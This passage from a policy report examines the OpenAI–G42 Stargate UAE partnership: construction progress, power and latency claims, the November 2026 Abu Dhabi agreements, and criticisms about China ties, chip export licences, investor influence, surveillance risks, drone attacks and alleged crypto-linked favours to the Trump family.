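Builders began clearing land on 9 June 2025, less than three weeks after the announcement. By 16 November, satellite images showed two partly finished buildings, which together should hold the first 200 megawatts. The partners had promised that capacity for 2026. UAE Preferred, a business website, gave a target of the third quarter, but in June 2026 TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reported only that the first phase should open before the end of the year.

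Epoch AI's entry, updated on 18 November 2026, still shows no working capacity. Epoch projects that both buildings will start operating in December, with computing power equal to 253,000 Nvidia H100 chips. If that happens, G42 will have gone from announcement to operation in about 19 months and only just kept its original promise.

The remaining 800 megawatts are much less certain. G42 said in October 2025 that it expected to finish the full gigawatt in three years, which would mean late 2028 (The National, *Stargate UAE progress*, 2025). Epoch AI's median estimate is January 2028, but its latest satellite image dates from November 2025 and shows no clear sign of work on further buildings. The war with Iran began three months after that image. A similar data centre in Ajman, another emirate, is running more than a year late. G42's date therefore looks more realistic than Epoch AI's, though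 it could also slip.

In MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *From Oil to AI*, G42's Talal Al Kaissi described "deep discussions" with American cloud companies about the campus's other four gigawatts. In September 2026, six people told Reuters that Emirati authorities were revising the plan because of the war. Under the revised plan, Stargate UAE would probably stay where it is, with better protection, and the rest of the campus would be spread around the country. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned. The part nearest to opening is 4% of the five gigawatts that the two presidents unveiled.

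#### Is there enough electricity?

Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, estimates that the full five-gigawatt campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand. At the same rate, the first 200 megawatts would use about 1% and the whole of Stargate UAE about 5%. The country can probably supply these smaller amounts, but it would need a lot of new generating capacity for the full campus. Its advantage at that scale would come more from the state's ability to pay for power stations and approve them quickly than from spare electricity.

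Supporters also stress location. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) presents the campus as a base from which American cloud companies could serve the nearly half of the world's population living within 2,000 miles, without long delays. In October 2026, G42's Peng Xiao spoke of reaching about four billion people and said AI services could become an Emirati export.

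These figures count people who live within range, and EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) notes that G42 named no overseas customers when it announced the project. The time saved is also small for many uses. Light takes about 16 milliseconds to travel 2,000 miles through a fibre-optic cable, while a chatbot often takes several seconds to answer. The saving matters more for live speech.

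### Keeping the region on American technology

OpenAI prepared the political argument for Stargate UAE two weeks before announcing the project. On 7 May 2025 it launched OpenAI for Countries, a programme for governments that want their own AI infrastructure (OpenAI, 2025). The company offered to help build data centres in the partner country, adapt ChatGPT to the local language and culture, and set up a fund for local start-ups. The partner would help pay and also invest in Stargate elsewhere. OpenAI aimed for ten partners in the first phase, and the UAE became the first.

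Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, explained the reasoning in Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025). He said the world would have to "choose between democratic AI and autocratic [AI]" and that there was a window to help much of it build on the democratic kind. In a policy paper the following month, OpenAI (2025) identified the autocratic rival as China, which it said was determined to lead the world in AI by 2030. It cited China's approval of ten new nuclear reactors in a single year as a sign of how seriously Beijing took the contest.

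The argument assumes that early choices last. A government that runs its services on American models, in data centres full of American chips, would have to retrain staff and rebuild systems to switch. Few countries can avoid the choice by building their own models. Albergotti (2026) writes in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that the most advanced models are out of reach for every country except the United States and China.

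The US government had similar aims. When the Commerce Department announced the campus, it said the computing capacity would be reserved for American cloud companies and other approved providers, and that the UAE would take strict measures to control access. According to Reuters, the UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centres in return for advanced chips.

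That would be a real change of position. In February 2024 Al Olama called the UAE a "very strong partner" of the United States but refused to rule out working with Chinese companies. If the UAE keeps the promise, supporters can call it the partnership's largest strategic result so far. American officials have also had motives unrelated to AI. In July 2026 Axios cited a Wall Street Journal report that the Trump administration was giving the UAE wider access to chips to reward its help in the war with Iran.

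#### How democratic is it?

OpenAI's definition of democratic AI included people's freedom to choose how they use AI and "the prevention of government use of AI to amass control", but the first partner country, the UAE, was a monarchy that restricts speech.

Albergotti reported in February 2026 that OpenAI and G42 were working on a version of ChatGPT for the UAE government, tuned to the local Arabic dialect and possibly with content restrictions. A person who worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would follow the monarchy's political line. OpenAI would still offer its global version in the country, but adapt it where Emirati law bans certain content and tell users when it did so.

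Supporters can argue that the realistic alternative is a Chinese or home-grown system that hides its restrictions, and that telling users an answer has been blocked is better than quietly giving them a false one. This is a reasonable defence of doing business in the UAE, but a weaker one of OpenAI's use of the word "democratic", because nothing in the published terms gives Emiratis more say over how their government uses AI. The partnership has so far done more to spread American AI than democratic AI, though OpenAI argues as if the two were the same.

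### The agreements of 2 November 2026

Altman met Abu Dhabi's crown prince, Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed, on 2 November 2026, and OpenAI signed four agreements with organisations in the emirate, three of them involving Inception42, a subsidiary of G42. The official text, carried in Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026), describes only one project as already working.

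| OpenAI's partners | Purpose | Status at signing |
|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi government | Help officials check applications against machine-readable rules | Food import pilot running; use for other permits and certificates planned |
| Mubadala and Inception42 | Find and analyse investments and assess their risks | Signed; no start date given |
| ADNOC, the state oil company, and G42 through Inception42 | Support operational, investment and commercial decisions | Signed; no start date given |
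| Inception42 | Bring OpenAI's models to government, large companies and education | Signed for five years |

The food import pilot shows most clearly what supporters hope for. Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement leads the work and runs the pilot with the emirate's food safety authority. The system works in three steps:

1. The department converts a defined set of policies and regulations into a form that software can read.
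2. OpenAI's model compares a case with those rules and produces an assessment, which an official can trace to the rule behind it.
3. The official makes the final decision and remains accountable for it.

This is closer to an ordinary sandbox than anything Altman described in 2024, because it has a named authority, a narrow subject and a person in charge of each decision. It also moved quickly. *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times* (Essaid, 2026) reports that the deal is meant to cut processing times from days to minutes, and cites a senior official who said the partnership began early in 2026.

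Abu Dhabi did not publish an error rate with the announcement or say how often officials overrule the model. The overrule rate would be especially useful, because an official who has to approve hundreds of assessments a day may stop checking them, and human review would then add little protection. This will matter more as such systems spread. In April 2026 the UAE government set a goal of using AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, in half of its sectors, services and operations within two years.

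The National's editorial *Why Abu Dhabi's AI deals have global implications* (2026) presents Abu Dhabi as proof that advanced technology and reliable government can strengthen each other. This may turn out to be right, but one pilot without published results is too little evidence.

The other agreements would bring OpenAI's models to the institutions that produce and invest much of Abu Dhabi's wealth. The emirate is becoming a large customer of a company it partly owns. ADNOC will run the models on computers inside the UAE, as the food pilot already does. Since Epoch AI shows no working capacity at Stargate UAE, the pilot must be using other data centres. Local customers evidently don't need a gigawatt of capacity yet, and the economic case for the larger project depends on how much demand will come from them, OpenAI itself and the rest of the region.

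The agreements support the claim that Abu Dhabi is settling on American technology, though they tie the emirate less firmly to OpenAI. Machine-readable regulations could in principle work with a competitor's model. The five-year contract with Inception42 probably does more to keep the emirate's business with OpenAI. If it took effect on signing, it would run until November 2031.

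## The case against, the replies and the evidence

Critics of the partnership doubt that G42 can keep American technology away from China. They also question what MGX gets from OpenAI for its money, how an unelected government will use OpenAI's models, and whether the data centres and the American permissions they depend on are reliable.

### Could American technology reach China through G42?

On 3 January 2024, eleven weeks after G42 signed its agreement with OpenAI, the Republican congressman Mike Gallagher asked the US government to investigate the Emirati company. In his letter as chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024), he told the Commerce Department that G42 had active relationships with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms group, and the genetics company BGI, both under US trade restrictions. He wrote that Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, was affiliated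 with a network of Emirati and Chinese companies that supported China's military. He warned that American hardware and software could pass to those companies. The committee's summary, *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (2024), listed OpenAI among the partners at risk.

Gallagher asked the department to consider adding G42 and 13 subsidiaries and affiliates to the Entity List, a blacklist of organisations that need government permission to receive American technology. He relied on press reports and on committee documents that the letter does not reproduce.

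G42 denied the allegations. It said its policy since 2022 had been to align with American partners and not to work with Chinese companies on advanced technology, according to AFP's *UAE tech firm pushes back on concerns over China ties* (2024). But G42 had announced only a month before Gallagher's letter that it would cut ties with its Chinese hardware suppliers (Fortune, 2023), so if the policy dated from 2022, the company was slow to apply it to its own equipment.

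#### What G42 changed

G42 then sold its stakes in Chinese companies, a step that Gallagher welcomed in February 2024, according to Export Compliance Daily's *UAE Firm Sells Chinese Investment Amid US Pressure*. But in July, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg (2024) that another Abu Dhabi firm, Lunate, had taken over G42's China fund, which held stakes in units of ByteDance and JD.com. Sheikh Tahnoon oversees Lunate too, so the investments remained under his control. Owning shares in ByteDance doesn't give that company any chips, so the transfer matters mainly as a test of good faith.

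Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024. The deal included a binding security framework, drawn up in consultation with both governments, and gave Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, a seat on G42's board. According to a Wall Street Journal report of July 2026, summarised in the Jerusalem Post's *Secret CIA mission reportedly boosted US-UAE AI cooperation*, a CIA officer sent to Abu Dhabi in 2023 to assess G42 also came to relay to Emirati officials what Washington wanted changed. G42 replaced Chinese technology and accepted new security checks. Fortune (2024) reported that Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser under President Biden, called the Microsoft deal a "positive development" because it had pushed out Huawei.

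Two Republican committee chairmen, Michael McCaul and John Moolenaar, were not satisfied. In a letter of 10 July 2024, published by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024), they accepted that Microsoft would restrict sensitive technology in the first phase of the deal. Because the second phase would involve exporting that technology, they asked for an official intelligence assessment of G42's Chinese ties before it began. They also noted that the UAE's president had just visited Beijing, where he reportedly discussed cooperation on AI.

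#### The best-documented case

The most serious published allegation is that G42 technology reached Huawei and that China used it to extend the range of its PL-15 and PL-17 air-to-air missiles. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that American intelligence agencies had learned of this in 2022. Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles* summarises the report, which relies on anonymous sources. The technology included software to optimise the missiles' flight. It was unclear whether G42 knew that the Chinese military would use it, and the UAE may not have broken any law.

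*American National Security for Sale*, a report by Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee, describes the same episode as G42 providing "U.S. technology". Middle East Eye's summary attributes the technology to G42 and does not call it American. If the technology was G42's own, the case shows that G42 passed sensitive software to a Chinese company, which is serious, but not that it diverted American technology. The episode also happened before G42 worked with OpenAI. Neither the congressional letters nor the staff report documents a case of American AI chips or OpenAI's models reaching China through G42.

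China could benefit even if nobody smuggles chips. A Chinese company could rent computing power in Abu Dhabi over the internet, perhaps through an intermediary. Someone could also copy a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and run the model elsewhere. Any data centre that runs OpenAI's models has to hold their weights. The plan for OpenAI and Oracle to operate Stargate UAE offers some protection against both risks, because G42 would own the site but not run the computers. It doesn't cover chips that G42 buys for its own cloud.

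#### What the licences require

The US government has become steadily more willing to let G42 have those chips.

| Date | US decision | What G42 received |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Preliminary agreement on up to 500,000 advanced chips a year for the UAE | A planned share of 100,000 a year |
| October 2025 | First licence, for American operators in the UAE | Nothing |
| November 2025 | Licence for G42 | Up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips |
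| July 2026 | Rule exempting approved recipients from licences | Exemption until 6 April 2027, with no stated limit on numbers |

Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*, citing Bloomberg, reported that the October licence excluded G42. A month later, the US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made G42's approval conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The statement did not list the requirements and said officials were still discussing them with G42.

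The July rule, Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), went much further, with exemptions for G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42, for UAE government agencies, and for eight American companies, including OpenAI. G42 and Core42 must "become U.S. companies" by April 2027 or apply again. The rule doesn't explain how G42, which the UAE's national security adviser chairs, would become American.

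A licence lets officials attach conditions to a shipment and refuse the next one. Without one, they must rely on general bans on certain users and uses, which still apply, and on the threat of removing G42 from the list. Officials had argued over G42's earlier licences partly because the company might serve Chinese customers. A former Commerce official says in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) that the new system gives the administration no opportunity for that debate. Freifeld also notes that the UAE is the only country in its new export category that belongs to none of the international export control groups.

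The department replies that the UAE now has a serious export control system of its own and that an American export control officer works there. That may be enough, but outsiders can't check. *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026), from the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, recommended publishing the security requirements. An independent audit would settle more, if the auditors could count G42's chips, see who rents them and report what they found.

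### What influence does MGX's money buy?

Neither OpenAI nor MGX has disclosed a board seat, special voting rights or information rights for MGX. Information rights would let it see accounts and plans that other shareholders don't. Large investors often negotiate such terms privately, so MGX could still have some of these rights.

An investor can ask for board seats and other commitments, as two related deals show. Microsoft obtained a seat on G42's board and a binding security agreement in return for its $1.5 billion investment. After an entity associated with Tahnoon bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, Xiao and G42's general counsel joined that company's board, according to Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee. MGX has bought OpenAI shares repeatedly since 2024 but has announced no similar arrangement.

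Votes alone would give MGX little power. Even if MGX bought all of the $20 billion in shares that OpenAI sought to sell in its late 2026 round, it would get only 1.6% of the company at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The stronger argument that MGX could have influence is that OpenAI needs investors who are hard to replace. In mid-November the round was still about $5 billion short, and an investor who could supply the rest could ask for something in return. OpenAI will probably need the same investors again, since the whole round would cover only about 3% of its commitments for chips and data centres.

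Abu Dhabi is also a customer of OpenAI and the host of its largest overseas data centre project. If Abu Dhabi's officials objected to what ChatGPT told users about the ruling family, OpenAI would understand the risk even if no one mentioned money, because the same government would have a say over its contracts, the data centre site and a likely source of its next funding.

OpenAI has some power of its own. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank have each promised it tens of billions of dollars, and MGX would damage its own investment by harming the company. OpenAI has also been slow to commit in Abu Dhabi. In September 2026 it still had not signed a lease at the campus, people familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal (*The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone*, MSN, 2026). G42 had by then been building for 15 months. With an almost finished building and no signed tenant,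 G42 is in a weak position to make demands, although it could offer the space to other American companies.

The reported link between the late 2026 investment and an option to lease computing capacity comes closest to evidence of a bargain. But the link is ambiguous, because an option does not oblige OpenAI to rent anything. The Emirati investors may have insisted on it to find G42 a tenant, but OpenAI could equally have asked for it to secure capacity without a commitment.

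OpenAI's planned stock market listing should make some of this clearer, because an American prospectus normally describes directors, voting rights and important agreements with major shareholders. But it lists individual shareholders only if they own more than 5%, and MGX may own less. Seeing any side agreement between MGX and OpenAI published would be more useful than knowing the exact size of MGX's stake.

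### Does the partnership strengthen an unelected government?

A government that intercepts messages needs people to read them, which limits how many residents it can watch closely. A language model that reads Arabic well could let it watch many more. The model could also answer millions of political questions in the way the government prefers. Critics therefore have reason to ask how much of this the UAE already does, and whether OpenAI's products add to it.

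The surveillance allegations extend to G42's leadership. Gallagher's letter describes DarkMatter, an Emirati company, as a G42 affiliate that makes spyware usable against dissidents, journalists and politicians. Gallagher also writes that Xiao has held leadership positions at Pegasus, a DarkMatter subsidiary unrelated to the Israeli spyware of the same name. The State Department has fined former American employees of DarkMatter for breaking arms export law. According to a New York Times report that the Senate Banking Democrats cite, Xiao also once ran a social media app that American intelligence agencies identified as a tool for tracking users' movements and conversations for the Emirati government. G42's digital surveillance work was also among the issues McCaul and Moolenaar raised with Microsoft.

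These claims come from American politicians and intelligence officials, and G42 has called suggestions that it acts unethically "unfounded and irresponsible". The fines are the best-established part because they are official penalties, but they concern former DarkMatter employees, not G42 or Xiao.

None of this evidence involves OpenAI's models. The announced purposes of the November 2026 agreements do not include policing or monitoring residents. But the five-year agreement with Inception42 is very broad, and its announced terms do not exclude the police or the security services.

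The clearest link between OpenAI's products and political control is the planned ChatGPT version for the UAE government. Albergotti's source said the government wanted a chatbot that followed the monarchy's line, but only a test of the finished product would show whether OpenAI agreed. Researchers could ask the Emirati and global versions the same questions in Arabic about the ruling family, political prisoners and the war in Sudan, then compare the refusals, omissions and claims in their answers.

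OpenAI can reply that it promised to keep its global version available and to tell users when it blocks content. Its usage policies also restrict surveillance. But those policies protect residents only if OpenAI can see how a government agency uses the model and is prepared to cut off a customer whose state also finances OpenAI. ADNOC and the food pilot run the models on computers inside the UAE, and the announcements do not specify who can inspect the usage records. A list of the agencies with access, and a right for OpenAI to audit them, would answer much of the objection.

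If OpenAI refused to sell to the UAE, the country could still use other companies' models and those it has developed itself. Under the July 2026 rule, its government agencies, including the armed forces, can also receive advanced chips without a licence. Without OpenAI, the state would therefore have somewhat worse and less convenient AI, but it could probably still automate surveillance. This weakens the claim that OpenAI is indispensable to Emirati power, but the company would still be responsible for whatever its own models did.

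### Are the sites safe?

Iran attacked data centres in the Gulf the day after the United States and Israel began striking it in early 2026. Its drones damaged Amazon facilities in Abu Dhabi and Bahrain. More than six months later both were still mostly offline, according to the Journal story carried by MSN, and Amazon had given no date for finishing the repairs. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) reports that Iran also named the planned AI campus in Abu Dhabi as a target.

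The Emirati plan to spread the rest of the campus over smaller, hardened sites would limit the damage from any one attack. It would help OpenAI less than other tenants, because Stargate UAE would probably not move, leaving OpenAI's partners with a gigawatt of capacity in one known place.

Amazon told its customers to move their data to other regions. A company answering ordinary ChatGPT questions could do the same and accept a small delay, but an Emirati ministry or oil company that keeps its data in the country for legal or security reasons could not. An attack would therefore do the most harm to the local customers the project was meant to attract.

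Supporters can point out that G42 kept building through the war and said its work was on schedule. A signed lease would be better evidence of confidence, because OpenAI would be committing its own money with full knowledge of the attacks. A published account of the air defences, the backup sites and who pays if a strike stops the service would also be better evidence.

### Did crypto money buy the American approvals?

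Four days before President Trump's inauguration in January 2025, an entity associated with Tahnoon agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial. The Wall Street Journal revealed the deal a year later. Drawing on its report, Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee say at least $187 million went to Trump family entities up front and at least $31 million to the family of Steve Witkoff, Trump's envoy to the Middle East.

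In a second transaction, announced in May 2025, MGX invested $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and paid in USD1, a stablecoin issued by World Liberty. A stablecoin is a digital token designed to hold a steady value, in this case one dollar. The issuer receives dollars for its tokens, invests that money and keeps the interest. Bloomberg calculated that a 4% return on $2 billion would bring in $80 million a year, of which the Trump family would be entitled to about $30 million.

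The Senate report lists ten decisions since then that helped the UAE, including the agreement on 500,000 chips and the licence for G42. It says the pattern raises the possibility of "pay to play". Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the committee, called the July 2026 export rule corrupt and asked Commerce officials to testify about it. The rule includes a promise to "favorably review" chip applications involving MGX.

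The administration publicly gives strategic reasons for the rule. In the Federal Register, the Commerce Department cites the UAE's help in the war with Iran, its defence partnership with the United States, its trade and its investments of more than $1 trillion. CNBC noted in *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) that nothing in the rule shows the crypto dealings influenced it. That is true, but officials would be very unlikely to state such a motive in a regulation.

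In November 2025 the Saudi company Humain received permission for exactly as many chips as G42, which suggests that G42 had no special advantage at that point. In July 2026 the UAE moved into an export category that excludes Saudi Arabia and Israel. By then it had both financial ties to the Trump family and a record of help in the war, so the timing does not show which of them explains the move. The dealings created a serious conflict of interest, but the published evidence does not prove that they bought a decision. Internal records showing who proposed the exemptions, and sworn testimony from the officials involved, could settle the question.

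OpenAI does not appear in either crypto transaction, but it depends on permissions that the next government may regard as tainted. American policy has already changed quickly. In May 2025 President Trump's administration withdrew a Biden-era plan, published four months earlier, to cap the UAE's chips, and 14 months later it removed the licence requirement for the main buyers. The Commerce Department made that last change without public consultation, and a later administration could reverse it in the same way.

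G42's exemption will expire when perhaps only the first fifth of Stargate UAE is running, so most of the project's chips would arrive afterwards. G42 might still be able to pay for chips that OpenAI receives and uses, provided G42 does not use them itself. The rule requires approval for the recipient and users of the chips but not for the purchaser, and OpenAI's exemption has no expiry date.
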